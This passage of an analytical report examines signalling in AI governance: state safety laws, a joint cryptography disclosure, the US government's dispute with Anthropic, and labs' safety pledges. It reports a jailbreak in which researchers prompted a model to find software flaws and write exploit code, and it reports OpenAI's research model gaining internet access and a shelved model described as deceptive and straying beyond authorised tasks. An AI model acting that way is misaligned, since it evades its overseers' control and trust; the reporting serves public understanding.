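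New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to a November 2026 article by the news site The Paypers, it also requires published frameworks, but gives developers only 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 too. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in July 2026 that the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits matter most for credibility because California and New York rely heavily on what companies and their employees report.

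New York's governor described the RAISE Act, when she signed it, as building on California's framework, so the three laws are not independent judgements about what developers should do. The second and third laws do make the commitment harder to escape, because a company that persuaded one state not to enforce its law would still have to comply with the others' laws. It is too early to know how much companies will change their behaviour, since California's law is less than a year old and the other two are not yet in force.

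### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, the rival companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, and promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

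Two government agencies had already made statements. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects sensitive American networks, told the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. NSA (2026) cited recent discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government, but named neither the companies nor the affected algorithms. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

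This agreement made it hard to dismiss the discovery as marketing. Anthropic and OpenAI both benefit if their models seem powerful, but each has a reason to expose the other's exaggerations. The NSA had more to lose by agreeing, because better encryption makes foreign communications harder to read. However, the American government was already promoting the switch before these discoveries became public. Mawson (2026), in *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption*, notes that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to speed it up in June. A call to hurry would therefore be weak evidence if the NSA had not also mentioned new discoveries.

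The sources also overlapped. The companies told the American government about the weaknesses and consulted it closely on what to disclose. The NCSC then learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse's use of the word "valid" suggests that British experts had assessed the discovery, but he referred questions to the NSA about who had made it. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had backed the government's guidance on 2 December. Their *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) supports the switch but does not mention the discoveries, so it does not help confirm them.

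The promise to switch early is better evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI are worried. They would have had to switch eventually, but doing it years sooner takes money and engineers' time. They would have little reason to hurry if they thought the weaknesses were trivial. When they made the promise, they had yet to spend most of that money and time.

The announcement was weakest on specifics. The companies and the American government did not identify the affected standards. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that they also did not explain whether the weaknesses break these standards completely or only undermine some of the mathematical assumptions behind them. People had good reason to believe the discovery was real but could only guess how serious it was. Johnson describes online speculation that RSA and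 elliptic curve encryption, two widely used methods, were badly compromised or broken, and that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

Separate research that Anthropic had published on 30 November made this worse. It described a theoretical quantum attack against the new post-quantum standards. When the NSA issued its warning two days later, it was unclear whether the two were connected. Anyone who confused them might have concluded that the NSA was urging a move to standards that were already failing. Whitehouse said the new discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as the published research, and the companies' joint statement also said the two were unrelated.

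The American government's messages about urgency also confused people. The NSA warned of a "significant threat", while a joint statement by the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, presented this as a disagreement between the government and the NSA, although the NSA had helped issue the joint statement. The two messages are compatible, because a weakness can be serious before anyone can exploit it widely.

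Anthropic had been able to say more about earlier findings. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack was easy to verify because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see the result within hours. The AES result was harder to check. In December the weaknesses were in cryptography currently in use, so publishing the methods could have helped attackers, and outsiders had to judge the claim mainly by who was making it.

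Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply that week, but the companies' joint statement did not start the fall. On 3 December the price was down about 13% and touched $50,926, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, attributed that day's selling "in significant part" to fears raised by the NSA's call. The price fell below $41,000 early on 5 December, apparently before the joint statement came out.

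Other things were also pushing the price down. Mawson quotes the data provider Trading Economics, which pointed to a $6.3 billion hack of the Binance exchange in October, uncertainty about American regulation and expectations of tighter monetary policy. The price roughly halved between 4 November and 5 December, and the published figures imply that about half of that fall came before the NSA's warning. Bitcoin also has a particular problem with upgrades. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reports that Standard Chartered halved its 2027 price forecast to $100,000 and warned that the network's decentralised governance could slow the change to new encryption. The price is therefore weak evidence of how serious investors thought the discovery was for everyone else.

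### Layering promises of restraint

The companies could at least begin their switch immediately. A country's promise about how it will use a future advantage is harder to support, because nobody can test it until the advantage exists. Patell and Guest think any one measure the United States could take in the near future to reassure its rivals would probably be inadequate, but several together may be enough.

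They identify two main obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that an amount of money that matters to a country today could be trivial once AI has transformed its economy. The second, the type shift problem, is that leaders and their aims change, and may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach.

Patell and Guest's proposals include:

- a law requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another state, with tighter reporting rules for covert action
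- respect for other countries' sovereignty in model specifications, the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, with audits if anyone removes it
- officials with a record of restraint in senior military and political posts
- regular diplomacy, which gives rivals fresh evidence about whether American aims are changing.

Some of these measures make others more effective. Rivals may not know about an official's record unless public statements draw attention to it. Research on making models follow their specifications is weak evidence of restraint, because developers want obedient models anyway. It is stronger evidence if the government has publicly promised restraint. A consultation law makes it politically harder for the president to break such a promise, because it gives Congress a chance to object first.

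Layering helps much less if one event can defeat every layer. A new president could replace the officials, abandon the diplomacy and order changes to the model specifications. Overwhelming power could make both foreign criticism and financial penalties ineffective. Patell and Guest's mathematical models treat each kind of cost separately, so they do not show how much combining them would add.

More speculative measures would limit what a future leader could do. The United States could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or systems that automatically disable important American assets after a first strike. Patell and Guest compare the second idea to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a complaint of serious non-compliance would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Such mechanisms could survive a change of leader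 better than a promise would. Rivals would still need proof that the United States had no unrestricted weapons in reserve and was not building any, and both sides would have reason to look for ways to manipulate the triggers.

A signal of restraint can also reveal too much about capability. If the Pentagon rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons to rule out first strikes with AI, rivals might infer that it expected to have new weapons capable of such strikes. Although the change would reassure them about American intentions, it would also alarm them about American power and could speed up the competition it was meant to ease.

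The measures may not have to last forever. A rival that expects to catch up in AI, or to gain some other strategic advantage, needs to trust American restraint only until then. Patell and Guest suggest using this period to negotiate a more stable arrangement.

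## When do a government's signals clash with those of its own AI companies?

In 2026 the American government declared Anthropic a security risk, used one of the company's models for intelligence work, barred foreigners from its two newest models, and lifted that ban 18 days later. Anthropic sued the government but kept cooperating with it. Foreign governments and other AI companies had to work out which of these acts, if any, indicated future American policy.

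Crossed signals like these come in four kinds:

- between senders, as when a government calls a model dangerous and its developer calls it safe
- between words and deeds, as when a government disclaims any power to license models and then blocks one
- over time, as when a government bans a model and clears it a few weeks later
- between agencies of one government, as when one office expels a supplier that another depends on.

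Each kind of clash calls for a different check. When two senders disagree, an observer can ask what each would gain from being believed. When words and deeds conflict, the deed usually deserves more weight because the sender gave up more to do it. When a policy changes, the observer can check whether there were new facts, since the change may be a sensible response to them. When agencies disagree, the observer can check which of them can overrule the other. Several steps in the dispute with Anthropic fit more than one kind.

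### The "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

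*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post summarising a later court opinion, gives the dates of what followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

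The "supply-chain risk" label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports both sides' stated concerns. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design so that the model would not do work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. Anthropic was worried that the military would use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones.

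This disagreement is hard to dismiss as staged because Anthropic put its military business at risk and the Pentagon gave up a leading supplier. The Pentagon's loss was probably easier to bear. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

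### Mythos and the two June orders

In April, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of companies and agencies access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they could repair their systems first. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one arm of the department was relying on a company that the department had ordered out of its systems.

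Meanwhile, in the second half of May, President Trump postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a policy of vetting such models could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It also states that nothing in the section on this scheme authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. A White House social media post, quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, denied that the government was overseeing AI models at all, saying this would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

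Three days later Trump signed a memorandum for the military and intelligence agencies, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against this policy. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. The official reasons were that soldiers must be able to count on their tools in wartime and that earlier policy had left them dependent on single vendors.

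The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but readers easily identified it as the target. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, described the memorandum as an invitation to every American AI company except Anthropic. It added that the NSA could keep using Anthropic's Mythos under a waiver.

### The export ban and its reversal

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. The company had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms.

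On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards.

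Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, produced the jailbreak by prompting Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same flaws and that all eight models it tested could write the same code. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that American export rules could not keep from foreigners. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

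The government said less in public. According to Fortune (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. The German broadcaster DW reported that a letter from Lutnick, seen by Reuters, tied the end of the ban to promises from Anthropic, including one to look for and deal with security problems proactively.

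| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public worldwide | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Selected American organisations |
| 1 July | The public worldwide | Selected American organisations, with talks on adding others |

To end the ban, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government computing power for joint research and earlier access to important new models. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the department praised safeguards that another part had treated as inadequate.

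Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 30 June, in which he told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model. Yet the company was still consulting the government about which foreign partners could have Mythos 5, so official consent evidently still mattered.

### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers against it. On 28 August a judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The courts had ruled on different laws, but a foreign official who saw only the headlines might think they had contradicted each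 other.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

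### What outsiders could infer

The table gives an inference each audience could reasonably have drawn at each step. There is little public evidence of what they actually concluded, except where the text below mentions a response.

| Step | An ally | A rival government | Another AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, March | Joint projects built on Claude may have to change supplier | Anthropic can refuse the Pentagon, which wants no such limits | Refusing the Pentagon can cost more than one contract |
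| Limited Mythos release, April | A private company decides who gets the best cyber tools | American organisations can find and fix their flaws first | A restricted release can still attract government users |
| Order of 2 June | American vetting of models will be voluntary | Washington wants to know what models can do but not to slow them | Early government access is optional |
| Memorandum of 5 June | A supplier's limits may not survive in American military contracts | One company's restraint will not bind the American military | Limits on use endanger contracts, unless the product is indispensable |
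| Ban of 12 June | Allies get no exemption and no warning | Washington thinks these models are dangerous in foreign hands | A voluntary scheme does not rule out a compulsory halt |
| Reversal, 26 June to 1 July | Access can return, but Americans come first | The ban may have been about a fixable flaw or about leverage | Concessions can get a model released |

The 12 June ban gave allies the strongest reason to change their beliefs. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos, and the EU lost it within days. Chatham House wrote on 2 July that the EU would "presumably" regain it, though Anthropic was then still negotiating access for international partners. A government that cared a great deal about its allies' access would probably have exempted them or at least warned them, so the ban was strong evidence that their access was not a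 priority. The G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced models. An ally in the scheme would have a clearer claim to access but would still depend on American consent.

Other AI companies had good reason to doubt that the June order was as voluntary as it sounded. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE, a risk intelligence company, quotes OpenAI as objecting that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI complied despite disagreeing, so observers could learn more about the government's influence from its conduct than from its statement. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they needed controls to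 check users' nationality.

The order and the ban did not conflict legally. The order's disclaimer covers only the section that set up the voluntary scheme, and the government imposed the ban under its export control powers. A careful lawyer could have noticed the disclaimer's narrow scope on 2 June. But most foreign officials would have read the order as a promise to let companies release their models, and would have seen the ban as breaking that promise.

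### Does contradiction always do harm?

Chatham House argues that the volatility harmed security as well as business, because it confused markets and because cutting off foreign safety institutes weakened the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. RANE warns that limits on releases could help Chinese competitors. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* interprets the two June orders as a turn towards caution, though by an administration struggling to settle on a clear policy. There is some support for that interpretation, since Mythos had given officials a new reason to worry about cyberattacks. The ban fits it less well, because officials lifted the ban within three weeks and, on Anthropic's evidence, the flaw that prompted it was minor.

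Contradictory signals can harm the sender but still help the audience. By mid-June, an ally that had trusted the United States to keep supplying Mythos knew it had been wrong to do so. The United States lost credibility, but the ally understood its situation better and had a reason to make other plans. Similarly, players in Duffy and Feltovich's games were mostly no worse off with crossed signals than with no signals.

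Frequent reversals are worse for the audience than a single contradiction. If a government changes course every few weeks, its latest act is a poor guide to its next one, and even a costly signal quickly loses its value. An ally in July knew that access could end overnight but had little basis for guessing when.

Open disagreement can also reveal how independent a company is. A rival might credit Anthropic's achievements to the American state, as Chinese military researchers did with DeepMind's. Suppose the rival thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be independent or to do whatever the state wants. If 25% of independent companies but only 5% of obedient ones would end up in a public court battle with the Pentagon, news of the case should raise the rival's belief in Anthropic's independence from 50% to 83%. These percentages are invented, but an obedient company should be less likely to end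 up in such a battle because staging one would be expensive.

However, a company that is independent of its government may still help it act against other countries. Anthropic's terms protected Americans from surveillance and ruled out autonomous weapons, but its engineers reportedly helped the NSA in operations against foreign adversaries. A Chinese official could accept that Anthropic makes its own decisions and still expect its models to help break into Chinese networks. The June memorandum also makes a company's independence less reassuring, because it pushes agencies to replace suppliers that refuse.

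### Learning from two biased sources

An observer can learn from two senders even if neither is impartial. Vaccari's *Competition in Signaling* (2022) models a decision maker who hears from two senders with conflicting interests, both of whom know the truth. Each can exaggerate, but bigger exaggerations carry bigger penalties.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator should approve an AI model if its true safety score is above 0 and block it otherwise. A developer leans towards approval and a critic towards blocking. Each point of exaggeration lowers the payoff of whoever exaggerates by 1. The critic's gain from a block is 4 minus the true score, because it objects less to a safer model, and the developer's gain from approval is 4 plus the true score. Vaccari shows that in a symmetric case like this, the regulator follows whichever report is further from 0.

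If the true score is 3 and the developer reports it honestly, the critic can get a block only by reporting a score below −3. The critic would have to exaggerate by more than 6 points to gain 1, so the critic tells the truth too. If the true score is 1, a block is worth 3 to the critic and requires exaggerating by only a little over 2 points. The critic can then gain by lying, and the developer may exaggerate in the other direction to prevent it.

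Opposed senders are therefore most reliable when the answer is clear and least reliable in close cases. When their reports point to different decisions, the regulator can conclude that at least one is misreporting and that the truth lies between their reports. Vaccari finds some misreporting in every equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour, in the model. But in the most plausible equilibria, the decision maker has some chance of learning the exact truth in almost every case.

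The argument over Fable 5 only partly matches this model. Anthropic named the other AI systems that could do what Fable had done, so outsiders could check the claim, and Anthropic would have lost credibility if it were false. The government gave no details, so it could exaggerate with little risk. Anthropic's account therefore deserves more weight on the narrow question of whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Amazon's report also deserves weight, because a company that sells Fable had little reason to invent a fault in it.

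But the senders in Vaccari's model know the same facts and report without consulting each other. The American government may have had classified information about who was trying to misuse the AI models. It had also negotiated with Anthropic for more than two weeks by 30 June, so their agreement that Fable was fit for release was weaker evidence than two separate judgements would have been.

### Deliberate ambiguity

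Some governments send mixed signals on purpose. The United States has long declined to say whether it would fight for Taiwan, partly to deter China from attacking and partly to discourage Taiwan from declaring independence. A clear promise to fight would make Taiwan less wary of declaring independence, and a clear refusal would make China less wary of attacking.

Ambiguity about AI releases could work similarly. A developer that knew exactly which models the government would block could build right up to that limit, while one that was unsure might stay further below it and consult officials early. After June, companies knew that vetting was voluntary but that an export order could stop a release within hours. This gave the government leverage, and Anthropic and OpenAI both made concessions.

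There is no good evidence that anyone planned it this way. Trump hesitated before signing the June order, and the ban interrupted the work of defenders whom American policy was meant to help. Deliberate ambiguity usually leaves one question open while keeping the rest of the policy steady, but in June the government changed who could use the models three times in 18 days.

### When a government denies and someone else contradicts it

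Audiences often hear a government's account alongside a rebuttal. Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, tested how people respond. In September 2024 they asked about 2,800 Americans to imagine that news outlets had accused an unnamed foreign government of invading a neighbour or of imprisoning its opponents. Some respondents read that the government declined to comment. Others read one of three replies:

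- a denial that it was responsible
- an attack on the law itself, such as a claim that rules against using force are obsolete
- an excuse, such as a claim that emergency action against terrorism was justified.

Some of those who saw a reply then read a rebuttal from a United Nations expert body. Everyone rated their support for four kinds of punishment, including economic sanctions, and Morse and Pratt combined these ratings into one score.

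Denials lowered support for punishment by 0.16 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and excuses lowered it by 0.28 points. Attacking the law had no statistically clear effect. Denials worked by making people less certain of what had happened, and excuses by making them less outraged. Excuses had about one and a half times the effect of the government's record of obeying international law.

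The UN rebuttal completely cancelled the effect of a denial. It recovered only about 0.1 points against excuses, so respondents remained more lenient than if the government had said nothing. Reminding people that critics had accused the UN of bias made no significant difference.

Morse and Pratt repeated the experiment with 285 government officials, most of them working on foreign or defence policy, and found a similar pattern. Excuses seemed to sway officials from richer Western countries, while denials seemed to sway those from the Global South, but these differences could be due to chance. The sample was also unusual, since only 2% of the about 22,000 people invited on LinkedIn took part and more than half of the final sample were American.

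The White House's statement that it was not overseeing AI models resembles a denial, and a publicly reported export order effectively rebuts it. The government's defence of the ban was more like an excuse, since it did not deny restricting Fable 5 but said that national security required it. If Morse and Pratt's findings apply here, many people would still have been inclined to accept the ban after Anthropic's technical reply.

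These experimental results may not carry over far to AI. The experiments concerned deaths and well-established laws, whereas few people have firm views about when a government may halt the release of an AI model. They also measured support for punishing a past act, while an ally deciding whether to depend on American models needs to predict future acts. Anthropic had money at stake, unlike the UN experts in the scenario, and AI has no international body with comparable standing to investigate a disputed claim about a model. A company's factual rebuttal will probably persuade fewer people than the UN's did, unless others can repeat the company's tests.

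## Can a company's own signals about safety and capability cancel each other out?

A company's own signals can contradict each other. Its safety reports and promises suggest caution, while its launches and interviews show what its models can do and how fast it wants to move. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner examined two examples in *Decoding Intentions*, both from soon after ChatGPT made chatbots popular.

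### The system card and the chatbot

In March 2023 OpenAI released its GPT-4 model with a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and what the developer has done about them. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treat the card as an attempt to demonstrate a commitment to safety through more than public statements. Researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks received it well. It seems to have been less convincing to a wider audience, and the three authors mainly blame OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT four months earlier.

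OpenAI intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview". It ran on GPT-3.5, a less advanced model that customers already used widely, which is presumably why OpenAI published no comparable safety tests for it. But ChatGPT's success alarmed other technology companies and led to the kind of race OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. These companies tried to speed up or get round their own safety and ethics reviews, and Google created a "green lane" for faster releases.

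The card's message could have failed in two ways. People who knew about both the card and the rush had to weigh conflicting signals. Many others used ChatGPT without ever hearing of the card, so for them the two signals couldn't cancel out. The case study's word, "overshadowed", covers both situations. Its evidence is competitors' actions and critics' comments on copyright, the treatment of data workers and jailbreaks. That evidence doesn't show how many people were in either group or what they believed.

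ChatGPT's launch was also weaker evidence about OpenAI's intentions than its consequences suggest. A careful company might well have added a chat window to a model already in wide use. If careful and careless companies were about equally likely to do this, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, however much the launch changed everyone else's behaviour.

### What kind of cost did Anthropic pay?

Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner argue that this showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that followed ChatGPT. Anthropic first offered Claude, by invitation only, in the week of GPT-4's launch, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* (2023).

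The case study classifies the lost revenue as an installment cost, a fixed cost "that cannot be offset over time". But sunk costs cannot be offset either. They differ from installment costs only in timing, since CSET describes sunk costs as "priced in from the start".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company plans to delay a model's release for six months and loses $10 million in revenue each month. After four months, $40 million is sunk, but the company can still avoid losing the other $20 million by releasing the model. "Installment" is therefore a reasonable label for the cost of Anthropic's delay while it lasted, as long as we remember that Anthropic could end the delay at any time. For anyone who learned about the delay after Claude came out, all the lost revenue was already a sunk cost.

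An observer can predict less from the revenue Anthropic lost in early 2023 than from revenue a company is still turning away, because the 2023 loss shows only what Anthropic wanted at the time.

Part of the cost may even have been reducible in Quek's sense. If a reputation for caution later attracted customers and staff, and Anthropic could keep that reputation only by staying cautious, then it recovered some of the money. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner reject this classification because Anthropic's motive was to promote good norms in the industry, not to win back the money through a larger market share, but Quek's scheme does not classify costs by motive.

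A more basic weakness of the delay as evidence is that a company with an unfinished product would also have released it late. Outsiders could not give Anthropic much credit for waiting without some way to confirm that Claude had been ready.

### How the case study became a signal

Toner worked at CSET and sat on OpenAI's board when the report came out in October 2023. The New York Times later quoted an email in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told colleagues he had reprimanded her for it. Altman thought the report was dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the report as an academic paper about how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of those developing AI.

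In November the board dismissed Altman, who returned within five days. Toner said (Fortune, 2024) that Altman responded to the paper by lying to other board members to try to push her out. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* repeats a similar account from the New Yorker, which relied on an unnamed source. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), thought the paper was only a pretext and that Altman wanted Toner gone because her departure would have given him a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint friendly directors.

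These accounts are compatible. Toner also says that the directors who dismissed Altman had distrusted him for years, so the paper may have triggered a conflict that would have happened anyway. The public evidence comes largely from people involved in that conflict.

Altman had a point that the paper carried weight. Directors usually have reason to praise their own company, so a director's criticism is more informative than the same criticism from a competitor. The paper was meant for policymakers, but Altman had to consider how regulators and journalists would interpret a board member's praise for a rival. Gwern objected that hardly anyone had read the paper. If so, the quarrel probably publicised the criticism far more than the paper did.

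### What Anthropic's delay predicted

Anthropic held Claude back only until a rival had something comparable. In September 2023 it made a stricter promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

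Anthropic soon stopped trailing its rivals. In March 2024 it announced Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks. People who had taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic would always let others go first were mistaken.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Firstpost describes the old pause requirement as removed, but the new policy still contains a narrower promise. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) quotes a commitment to delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A pause, which under the old policy depended on whether Anthropic had adequate safeguards, now also depends on Anthropic's own view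 of how far ahead it is.

Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for risk reports, external reviews of them and a safety roadmap. In Quek's terms, Anthropic loosened a tied-hands pledge and took on installment costs, because it has to keep producing reports and answering reviewers. Outside review would be awkward for a careless company, but reviewers can only describe a risky release, not prevent it as the old promise was supposed to.

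In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. One company's revision of its policy doesn't justify that conclusion, but other companies' promises do look weaker if the developer with the best reputation for safety could not keep its own.

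Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between April and the end of May, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. These edits may be minor, but they show how easily the company can change its terms. Even under California's SB 53, a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why it made the changes.

Six weeks after dropping the stricter pause, Anthropic again held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and shared it only with its Project Glasswing partners. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for the model on 7 April, and that internal documents described it as the company's most capable so far. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public two months later.

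The 2023 delay therefore predicted Anthropic's conduct fairly well for observers who noticed its condition. Both times, Anthropic held back a model while it believed it was ahead and then released one to a wider group. The delay was poor evidence that Anthropic would stop for safety reasons while rivals kept going, and the 2026 policy no longer promises this. Releasing a model that the old policy would have stopped would be much stronger evidence of carelessness than withdrawing that promise.

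### OpenAI's pause, shelved model and critics

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said frontier training now runs without live internet access and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

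During the pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

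OpenAI was holding back its next model just as a competitor caught up, which made the delay a greater sacrifice. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model a score of 53 on its index of model intelligence, level with OpenAI's existing GPT-6 Astra. But the sacrifice was limited, because OpenAI still had a model at the top of the index and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

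By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports. In September, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic, warning that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

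The table compares what the two companies gave up with how easily a careless company could have done the same.

| Act | Cost to the company | Could a careless company have copied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays Claude, until March 2023 | Lost sales, of unknown size | Only by accident, if its product was not ready |
| Anthropic promises to pause, September 2023 | Little until a model outgrows its safeguards | Yes, if it expected to rewrite the promise |
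| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Public sales of its best model | Probably not, unless it lacked the computing power to serve everyone |
| OpenAI pauses work, September 2026 | Eleven days of work on its best models | Yes, if it feared another escape or a lawsuit |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A planned launch, and an embarrassing admission | Less easily, unless the model was also too unreliable to sell |
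| OpenAI says it slows down when necessary, October 2026 | Nothing | Yes |

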